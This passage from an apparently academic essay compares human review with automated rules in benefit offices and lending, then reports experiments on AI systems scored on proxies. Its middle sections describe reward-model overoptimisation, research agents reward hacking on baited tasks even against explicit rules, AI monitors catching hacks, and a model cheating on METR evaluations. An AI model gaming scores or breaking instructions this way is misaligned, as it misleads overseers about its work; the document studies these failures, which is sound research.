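The model so far assumes that review changes only the number of errors. Removing people from decisions can also change what an office knows, which errors it makes and who has to correct them. Economists have proved versions of some of these effects in models, while others are supported only by argument and example.

*Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2002) formally models the loss of soft information, though in banks. It compares a small firm, whose manager decides where to invest, with a hierarchy in which head office can move the money elsewhere. A loan officer in Little Rock may learn over the years that a local business owner is honest and prudent, but cannot document this for his superiors. If they can shift his lending budget to Tulsa, his research may go to waste, so he does less of it. In the working-paper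 version (Stein, 2000), knowing his own projects is worth a quarter less to a manager when head office always succeeds in its own, cruder research.

Results can reverse when staff can put what they know into a verifiable report. A good report then brings in more money, and with Stein's illustrative figures, the manager's gain from being informed can be roughly ten times as large as in the small firm. Hierarchies therefore suit mortgage lending, where tax returns contain much of what a lender needs. When managers in Stein's model can choose how much to document, they write too many reports and gather too little of the knowledge that cannot be put in a report. Stein did not model software, but a plausible analogy is that an officer who cannot restore a payment has little reason to telephone recipients, and her office may stop collecting the information that would have exposed a bad proxy.

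A single rule also produces the same error in every similar case. Suppose 1,000 recipients return by ferry. If separate officers each misjudge such cases 10% of the time, independently, about 100 people lose their allowance, almost always between 70 and 130. If there is instead a 10% chance that one program treats all ferry passengers as emigrants, the average is still 100, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. The same people will also lose their allowance again next year. However, an error that affects 1,000 people is easier to notice than scattered errors, and one correction fixes it for everyone.

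Something similar can happen when institutions share an algorithm, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examines whether this causes the same people to lose out repeatedly. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate for each user alone. If the shared algorithm underrates an able applicant, she has no second chance with an employer who would have ranked her differently.

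Later work limits the result. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds that the informational argument favours variety, provided the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the varied ones. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in one hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there does not seem grave. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that closer agreement between decision-makers makes the outcome more efficient, but inequality may grow if they agree more about one group of applicants than another.

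The claim that fixed rules are easier to game than human officers rests mostly on informal argument. An emigrant who learns that a return flight clears his record can rely on it every time, whereas officers differ and may ask an unexpected question. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* raises the same concern about conferences, where authors would have an incentive to write for a language model's prompt if the model decided which papers to accept. The proposal therefore hides the model's ranking from the people who decide. But people can also game officers, with charm or a bribe, and no theorem shows whether rules or officers are easier to game.

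### Discretion moves to the designers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how computerisation changed the role of officials' judgement in two Dutch systems. Officials who awarded student grants once knew many of the students, telephoned them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s and at first only stored records and printed decisions. But automating one step forced the agency to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided.

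Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge had the final say. Under the new system, cameras photographed number plates and a central agency sent out fixed fines without human intervention.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion has moved to system designers, who decide how to define a vague term and which databases to link. The designers of the student finance system, for example, had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. A caseworker who misread the same rules would have affected only the students whose files she handled. Since the designers are in effect writing rules, Bovens and Zouridis want parliament to be able to check their work. They limit their claim to large agencies that process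 thousands of routine legal cases and exclude work such as teaching and nursing.

Both Dutch systems also moved the burden of proof to the student or driver. An official looked at a grant or fine only if that person objected. The agency that collected the fines initially left its telephone number off the penalty notice. Prosecutors could once lower the fine of a driver who proved that a speed sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

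Review on appeal fits the two-filter model. Here *c* is the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed. If a fifth of wrongly treated people appeal and nine-tenths of those appeals succeed, *c* is only 0.18.

Late correction is a problem for the institution as well as for the person left without money. An officer who handles stops herself and sees her third ferry ticket in a week can ask whether the rule is faulty. If the first appeals take ten weeks to arrive, the program will apply the rule for ten weeks before anyone has reason to check it. The student grant agency reorganised around 1996, about ten years after a law removed its caseworkers. By then its managers thought it had lost sight of the students. This history illustrates the argument about feedback but cannot prove it, because poor computer systems and bored staff also contributed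 to the complaints.

### The case for rules

Officials in the old student grant office sometimes gave girls smaller grants on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. At other times, the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that he could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis acknowledge that software ends such arbitrariness. They also cite research on comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where software supported only part of the decision and staff relied on it too heavily. They suggest from this evidence that a partly automated office may be worse than one run entirely by people or entirely by software.

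Reviewers may also have their own interests. The managers in Stein's model want larger budgets, so they always describe their projects as good if head office simply asks about them. Kerr's Florida psychiatrist earned more for finding people incapacitated.

The broadest argument for rules comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared experts' predictions with statistical ones in a 1954 book. An early such comparison was a study of parole in Illinois, published in 1928 by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had held a job, and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his method with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. One psychiatrist was right about 30% of the men he expected to violate parole,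 and the other was right about 51%. The points system matched the better psychiatrist on violations and was slightly more accurate than either about the men who would succeed. It also gave a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

Later reviews mostly agree with Meehl. Ægisdóttir and colleagues compiled 48 predictions in 2006 and found that statistical methods did better in 52%, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were comparable in the rest. Diagnosis appears to be different. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found, from limited evidence, that rules were rarely superior to doctors' judgement and that missing fewer illnesses generally meant ruling out illness in fewer patients.

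Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives a mathematical reason for Meehl's result. Suppose both sides have the same data, the possible outcomes are few, and the judge scores predictions by their average success. Sort people into groups with identical data *x*, and let *q* be the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs. If S(p, y) is the score for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*, the group's average score is

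$$q\,S(p,1) + (1-q)\,S(p,0)$$

This expression contains no information about any individual, so the best prediction depends only on *q* and on how the judge scores predictions. For example, suppose 100 recipients have identical files and 70 of them have emigrated. A rule that treats them all as emigrants is right 70 times. An officer who knows the 70% figure and picks 70 of the recipients as emigrants on an uninformative hunch will be right about 58 times. The differences in how she treats identical files are noise, though they look like individual attention.

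The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so, because his future depends on the pattern of his own life. When doctors made similar complaints, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be useless too.

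Meehl granted that experts sometimes have relevant information that the statistical table lacks. In his example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%. Meehl argued that institutions should score experts' claims to have spotted an exception like any other prediction, and ignore those claims if they prove less accurate than the table.

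The proof assumes that the officer and the program have the same data, so it does not cover the ferry passenger, whose ticket only the officer has seen. The ticket is a "broken leg", a relevant fact missing from the program's data. The proof also takes the outcome *y* and the scoring method as given. The choice of measure then already determines the best procedure, which Recht calls metrical determinism. If *y* is a proxy, such as billed health care in place of illness, the rule will be the best available predictor of bills, but predicting bills better than the doctor does shows little about which of them is better at recognising illness.

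Recht adds that, in practice, statistical rules lose accuracy as populations change, and some medical risk scores remain in use for decades although they become ineffective within years. Recht also notes that staff who spend their time deferring to software can lose their expertise. By the time an office's rule has lost accuracy, its reviewers' *c* may therefore have fallen too.

### Combining two judgements

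Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any fixed rule for combining an officer's and a program's probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes be less accurate than the worse of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This is true even when both are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which one of them gives a 90% probability, 90% turn out positive.

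For example, suppose the office has 35 cases, and the program and the officer each estimate the probability that the person in each case has emigrated.

| Number of cases | Program's estimate | Officer's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | Emigrated |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | Resident |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | Resident |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Emigrated |

The program and the officer are both calibrated. Each gives a 90% probability of emigration in 30 cases, of which 27 are emigrants, and 40% in the other five, of which two are. Alone, each is right in 30 cases. If the office follows whichever is more confident, or averages the two estimates, it is right in only 27. It would be right in 33 if it treated every disagreement as a sign of residence, but it can't learn this rule from the estimates alone. It would have to record both judgements and the true outcome of each case.

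The theorem shows that bad combinations are possible, not that they are typical. Peng and colleagues note that combining judgements works well when the errors are independent, as in a jury whose members are each more likely to be right than wrong, or when someone has learned from data how the errors overlap. The theorem also leaves the office one safe option, which is to follow the program except when the officer is certain, provided that her certainty is always justified. A genuine ferry ticket comes close to justifying certainty, but a feeling that the recipient sounds honest does not.

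### When review pays

Let *L*<sub>w</sub> be the loss from a wrong action, such as stopping a resident's allowance, *L*<sub>m</sub> the loss from missing a correct one, and *k* now the cost of reviewing one flag. Review pays when

$$c(1-\pi)L_w > b\pi L_m + k$$

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents per flag, and the right side is the harm she causes plus the cost of her check. Suppose an error of either kind costs £1,000 and a check costs £20. With the values from the start of the section, each review prevents £200 of harm and costs £50, made up of £20 for the check and £30 of harm from emigrants whom the officers wrongly clear.

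If the program improves until 95% of its flags are correct, the same officers prevent only £25 of harm per flag at a cost of £67.50. Out of 10,000 flags, they clear 250 residents and 475 emigrants. Precision still rises from 95% to 97.3%, so an office that measured only precision would credit its reviewers with an improvement even though they added to its errors. With these figures, review costs more than it saves once more than about 87% of flags are correct. But if a wrong stop costs £5,000, for instance because people lose their homes, review saves more than it costs even at 95%.

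*Counting the Bandages* uses a special case in which checking finds every error and never creates one. A full check takes 27 minutes and an uncaught error wastes ten hours, so checking saves time when more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong.

We can apply Meehl's test of experts' exceptions here by counting how many overrides are right. When 60% of the program's flags are correct, 87% of the officers' overrides are right, but when 95% of the flags are correct, only 34% of the overrides are, even though the officers' *c* and *b* have not changed. The share of correct overrides may therefore be low because the program has improved, or high because the program is bad.

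The condition also depends on whose losses the office counts. A wrongly stopped recipient bears most of the £1,000 loss, while the office may spend only £50 on reinstating her. If the office counts that £50 instead of the full loss, review at 60% correct flags appears to save £10 per case and cost £50, so the office will conclude it should stop reviewing.

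## Experiments on AI systems trained or scored on a proxy

Researchers who train AI systems can often compare a proxy with the goal it stands for, which the benefit office can't readily do. They can have a system produce thousands of answers, score each one on both the proxy and the goal, and repeat the process with stronger or weaker optimisation, all without putting anyone's allowance at risk. But they first have to define the goal as something they can measure, and their definition may itself be a proxy. Researchers have measured the goal using another AI model's scores, hidden test data and the verdicts of experienced programmers.

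### Over-optimising a reward model

Companies that train chatbots want answers that people prefer, but people are too slow and expensive to grade every answer. The companies therefore ask people to compare a limited number of pairs of answers, and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would choose. They then optimise the chatbot to score well on the reward model, which is the proxy for human preference.

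In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as this optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the goal. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models. The proxy models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the gold model had 6 billion.

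They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the system writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, much as the employer in the earlier example hired the top scorer among *n* applicants. In reinforcement learning, repeated training changes the system itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The team measured the strength of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the system's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. For best-of-*n*, the divergence depends only on *n*:

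$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The average gold score, measured from its starting level, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. Both values differ by method. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, choosing from 10 answers gives a gold score of 0.90, choosing from about 1,400 gives the maximum of 1.25, and choosing from 60,000 gives 1.16. The proxy score rises throughout. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so it correctly predicted results that were not used to choose it.

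The fall in gold scores does not fit the simplest theoretical model, in which the goal and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed. Either the errors had a different distribution, such as one with heavy tails, or something else caused the fall. Gao and colleagues expect that the main cause was extremal failure, because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from, but they did not test this separately.

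Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More labels also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising the system for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The team cautions that this result may depend on their training settings. They also calculated, but did not test, the benefit of collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy *k* times along the way. Under simplifying assumptions, this adds βd log *k* to the final score under reinforcement learning.

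The main limitation is that the labels come from the gold model rather than from people, so the experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Human graders supplied the labels in that case, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded the same trick.

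Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, a simple feature that such training tends to exaggerate, did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. GPT-4 judged which answers were better, so the goal was again a model's opinion.

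The 2022 experiments had produced no clear rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons, a designer learns something about at most 2*M* answers. Even if she could rank all of these perfectly, she could do no better than choose the best one. If the answers' true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 2*M* answers is on average no more than σ√(2 log 2*M*) above the mean. A separate argument limits the gain to σ√(2*K*), where *K* is the KL divergence that the designer allows. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

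$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The practical advice is to let *K* grow with log *M*, because a smaller *K* wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores, although for the smallest proxy a version without the square root fitted about as well. Extra data helps slowly under this formula, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log *M*) by only 40%. The team found each peak from the gold scores, which a company with only a proxy cannot do. No experiment described here has yet traced the curve against human preferences, which the team names as a subject for future tests.

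### Reward hacking by research agents

The systems in those experiments could only write answers. An AI agent can also edit files, run programs and decide what to try next, often for hours, so it has many more ways to raise a score. *Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents take a shortcut when one is available. Each agent received a table of training data and a public test set, and had to build a program that predicted well on the public set. The researchers also scored the program on data hidden from the agent. The public score was the proxy, and the hidden-data score represented the goal.

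In one task, the data resemble readings from many devices, each with its own fixed offset. The same devices appear in the training data and the public set, so a program can do well by looking up a device's earlier readings. The hidden data come from new devices, so the lookup is useless there, but a model of the other variables still works. In a second task, the public set contains near-copies of training examples. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no legitimate method can beat 50% accuracy, and the right response is to report that there is no pattern.

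The judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the device task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. In half of the runs, the researchers added a rule against relying on leaked data, duplicates or overlapping devices:

| Agent | Runs judged as hacks, basic instructions | With the added rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
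| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in 99 of 178 runs. In the other 79, the rate was 46.8%. DeepSeek's increase could be due to chance.

Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged each run from its code, its logs and both sets of scores. They agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (kappa corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1). Both models come from companies whose agents were in the test, so the researchers added a third judge from an unrelated model family. It classed 59.5% of runs as hacks. The first two judges agreed least on the coin-flip task, with a kappa of 0.52, because they differed over how large a gain could be luck.

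Two AI judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. The researchers collected 31 human verdicts, mostly on difficult cases, and 25 of these allowed a clear comparison with the AI judges. Each judge matched the human verdict in 19 of the 25 cases. The two judges agreed with each other in 23 cases and matched the human verdict in 18 of those. Because the cases were harder than average, these figures do not measure the judges' overall accuracy.

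The definition of a hack matters as much as the judges' accuracy. Prasad and colleagues told the judges to count as a hack any final program that did well in public and badly on the hidden data, even if it got there through ordinary optimisation. The basic instructions were to get the lowest error and not to use the test labels. They left out that the hidden data would contain new devices, and using a device's history would be sensible if the same devices returned. The 60.2% rate under the basic instructions is therefore better read as a rate of proxy failure than of cheating. The 54.0% rate under the added rule is stronger evidence that agents break instructions, because these shortcuts were named in the rule.

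The agents' own notes support this reading. Another AI model examined the notes from the 681 runs that both judges had classed as hacks and found that in 404 of them (59%), the agent had identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. The added rule changed the notes more than the programs. In matched pairs where the agents submitted hacks in both runs, the share of notes in which the agent questioned the method's validity rose from 9.7% without the rule to 26.5% with it.

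These rates apply to tasks that contain bait. Before building BAITBENCH, the team ran several agents on an existing open-source research project and saw no clear cheating, even after telling the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results. In another trial, an instruction to log every experiment seemed to stop the cheating, which fell from two of three runs to none of three. BAITBENCH required such logs throughout, but agents still hacked in most runs. When the researchers also asked agents to record whether each experiment was valid, agents hacked in 56% of active runs, the same rate as without the request.

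Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, report that in their preliminary experiments agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. This result can't be compared directly with BAITBENCH's 54%, because they give no rate and their agents worked on different tasks. They were studying whether an AI monitor can find a hack in the record of an agent's work. Because natural examples were scarce, they planted hacks in 128 records and added 41 records that contained real hacks. Two AI models checked the planted hacks and people settled disagreements. People also audited the real hacks.

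A typical record was over a million characters long and contained 264 commands, only one of which was part of a hack. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found on average 73% of the hacking commands in a record, and 70% of the commands it flagged were part of a hack. Every record contained a hack, so the test does not show how often a monitor would wrongly flag a record without one. That rate matters when monitoring ordinary work, where most records may contain no hacks.

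### People who direct an agent while it works

Li and colleagues also tested what people add before and during an agent's work, not just when they check the finished product. They asked an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to write a benchmark, a set of test problems for other AI systems. The agent tried to lower those systems' average score. A low score was a proxy for problems that are hard and worth solving, but a poor one on its own, because broken or impossible problems also lower the score.

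An AI reviewer checked every version for defects. In one run, the version with the lowest, and therefore best, score so far (47.4 out of 100) failed the review because its problems were not feasible. The agent went back to an earlier version and later reached 43.5 with problems that passed every check. If it had followed only the score, it would have built on the defective version.

Detailed human direction made more difference than a brief request. On a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, a one-sentence brief led to a score of 84.4, while a full specification with selected source material led to 43.5. On a benchmark about faulty training code, the team split a stalled run in two. The version that received human advice reached 64.2, and the version that continued alone reached 88.1.

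The evidence is thin. Each benchmark had only ten problems, and the full specification was provided together with the source material, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The same model also wrote the benchmark and served as the AI reviewer. Still, people told the agent more exactly what the score was meant to represent, which approval at the end could not have done.

### Code that passes its tests

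A programmer who wants to change an open-source project submits a patch, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 problems from such projects, instead counts an AI system's patch as a success if it passes automatic tests.

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, compared automatic tests with its staff's judgement of whether a project could merge an AI agent's code without substantial extra work. The comparison used one attempt at each of 18 real tasks. METR reported that the agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was, because it lacked adequate tests, broke formatting rules or was of poor quality.

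In a larger study by METR (2026), four active maintainers from three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They were not told who or what had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

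After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of their objections concerned style and project standards. Others were more serious, such as that a patch broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. METR also found weak evidence that scores from maintainers were improving more slowly than scores from tests, but this result depended on which models it included.

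The human standard is noisy too. Maintainers accepted 68% of the patches that a project had once accepted, although they rated 85% of those patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. They were also working in unusual conditions, reviewing old problems without their normal automatic checks. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

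Automatic tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI explained in a July 2026 audit of coding benchmarks that developers write the tests in a patch to check one particular change, so the tests may reject another solution that works equally well. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that an OpenAI audit from February examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, which is 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions.

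METR's own check found less evidence that the tests reject correct solutions. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. Both results can be right, because OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected one among these patches. METR's sample was also small.

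A benchmark score is hard to interpret when the tests pass some bad patches and fail some good ones, because the errors can cancel out. If the tests pass ten bad patches and fail ten good ones, the total is correct even though 20 verdicts are wrong. A company that used the score to compare models might not notice, but one that merged every passing patch would add ten bad patches to its code.

### How one model got three scores

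METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete. It gives the model over 100 coding tasks, records how long each takes a person, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon.

In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended heavily on how METR scored attempts to cheat. METR had detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) noted that the last figure is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable.

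A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, so it can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model honestly completes three of ten tasks of a certain length, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator discards those four attempts. These tasks are therefore beyond the horizon under the first rule, within it under the second and exactly at it under the third.

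An automatic scorer that nobody checked would have recorded the highest figure, about 24 times METR's usual measure of 11.3 hours. The 11.3-hour figure may also be wrong. It is too low if the model could have honestly completed some of the tasks it cheated on, and too high if METR missed some cheating. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

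A limitation of METR's account is that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post before publication, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation.

### From AI systems to institutions

The numbers from these experiments do not apply directly to a public office. BAITBENCH's 57% depends on shortcuts that researchers planted, and the point at which gold scores peaked depends on the size of the reward model and its training data. In an office with a fixed rule, only managers, staff and claimants adapt, and they have their own interests and may fear dismissal or prosecution. A written prohibition lowered hacking by six points among AI agents, but this result does not show how caseworkers would respond to one.

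The maintainers in METR's study were also better placed to check the work than many officials are, because they knew their projects and could read the whole patch. Developers may not have time to do this for all the code that AI now writes. An officer who reviews the ferry passenger's case cannot see the ticket on her screen. Errors also differ in their consequences, since rejecting a good patch wastes some of a programmer's time, whereas confirming a wrong flag leaves someone without money. An average score across answers or patches does not show whom the errors harm.

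Researchers detected the fall in gold scores, the useless lookups in BAITBENCH and the patches that maintainers would reject only because they had a second measure that the systems were not optimising. The benefit office also needs such a measure. It could use full investigations of a random sample, as long as its managers' pay does not depend on the results.

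## Trials that varied how far people could override a score

An office can't judge its officers' overrides by comparing the cases they changed with the cases they left alone, because the officers chose which cases to change. An officer who overrides the program only when a file is confusing may have a worse record than a colleague who never does, even if she improves every decision she changes. A trial can avoid this problem by randomly choosing half of the officers to have the power to restore payments, while the other half must follow the program. Both halves then handle similar cases, so a clear difference in results must come from the power to override.

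These trials have mostly taken place in lending and retail, where a bad decision shows up in the accounts within weeks or months. Some let a group of lenders adjust a program's output to test whether the adjustments help, while others split applications between people and a program to test whether the program could replace the people.

### Information outside the program's data

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a trial with 428 companies that in effect lend to their customers by letting them pay after delivery. All were clients of Credit2B, a credit-information company whose machine-learning model scores how likely each customer is to pay on time and recommends a credit limit. The average lender had more than 7,000 customers and relied heavily on these recommendations. From 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders saw a slider that raised or lowered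 the limit, and Credit2B told them to move it if they had private information about a customer. The other half saw only the recommended limit. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

The gap between actual loans and recommended limits grew by 18% more among lenders with the slider than in the control group. Lenders with the slider trimmed many limits slightly and raised a few by a lot, but did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, late payments to these lenders fell by 13% more than in the control group. Their customers' average credit score from Experian, a separate agency, also rose by 2 to 3 points more on a scale of 100.

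The improvement came mainly from privately owned customers with no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. The control group did just as well with public companies and with private companies on social media. The model had little data on the most obscure firms, whereas a supplier that takes their orders every month may know a good deal about them. One comment in Credit2B's files records a customer's assurance that it would pay eventually, because the supplier had given it generous terms from the start.

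The slider had the opposite effect on customers whom many lenders were competing for. Among these customers, lenders who could adjust the limits had more late payments than the control group, and their customers' scores fell by 1.2 points more. But these lenders' total orders also grew by 68% more. Costello and colleagues suggest that the lenders knowingly took on risk to win sales. If so, the credit score was a proxy for what the lenders wanted, and some overrides that look like mistakes when judged by that score were corrections to it. The order figures cover each lender as a whole, so the extra orders may not have come from the risky customers.

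The control group did not follow the model strictly, so the trial compares more discretion with less. Before the trial, lenders' actual loans differed from the recommended limits by 62% on average. Costello and colleagues did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, which makes a chance finding more likely, although they took the groups from earlier research on lending. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Late payment is an imperfect measure of loss, because a customer who pays three weeks late has still paid. However, the pattern was much the same for a stricter measure, debts that lenders handed to collection agencies.

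Tax inspectors may have a similar advantage where the authorities hold little data on firms. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019), in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, registered a trial with Senegal's tax administration to test this. Inspectors picked about half of the year's audits, and a risk-scoring formula picked the rest. For desk audits, which inspectors do from documents, each inspector chose 45% of her cases, the formula chose 45%, and the last 10% were drawn at random, according to *How To Target Enforcement* (2021).

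The inspectors chose audits better than the formula did, but estimates of the difference vary widely. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues) reported that audits chosen by the formula were 18 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 89% less evasion than those chosen by inspectors. The World Bank's summary of the same trial gives 17 points and 47%. These are probably the later figures, since they accompany the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), a set of files for checking the results. The formula's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

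How much evasion an audit detects depends on effort as well as on the choice of firm. An inspector who picked the firm herself may have a better idea of where to look, or may be more eager to prove herself right. If an audit never takes place, it detects nothing, even if the formula chose the firm well. The trial therefore supports letting inspectors choose the firms they will audit, but it doesn't show how much of their advantage came from knowing which firms evade tax.

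Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that loan officers at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses added more to profits when they used more soft information, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. According to the paper's slides, officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, a program decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and officers have since decided with the program's advice. Business conditions in China also changed over those years, so comparing profits across the three periods is not a fair test of the three methods.

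### Where the program did better

Car loans gave the opposite result. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied 140,000 applications at a lender described in the paper's slides as one of the ten largest in the business. Each application went at random either to human underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms, or to a program. The program's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

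The published version of *Rise of the Machines* shows that people and the program performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people fell behind as loans became riskier and more complex. The gap was also wider at cut-offs where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. Indarte (2021), who discussed the paper at a conference, describes these as the points where there is most to gain from manipulation.

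These findings are compatible with the slider trial. A complex loan application contains many recorded figures, which a program can weigh more consistently than a person can, while a private company that publishes no accounts supplies few. The tasks also differed, since the underwriters handled the whole decision, while the lenders with the slider started from the model's answer and could leave it unchanged.

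Profit is close to what a lender wants, but borrowers may judge the loans differently. The program's loans had fewer defaults but also higher interest rates, so some of the extra profit came from borrowers paying more interest.

Officials in Senegal did worse than an algorithm at valuing property, although inspectors there had outperformed a formula at choosing audits. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, used Dakar's first digital property-tax census to randomly vary how much officials or an algorithm determined each valuation, then compared the results with real estate assessors' valuations. The algorithm was more accurate, and it did more to ensure that owners of similar properties paid similar tax and that owners of more valuable ones paid appropriately more. Methods that combined the algorithm with officials' judgement did worse than the algorithm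 alone.

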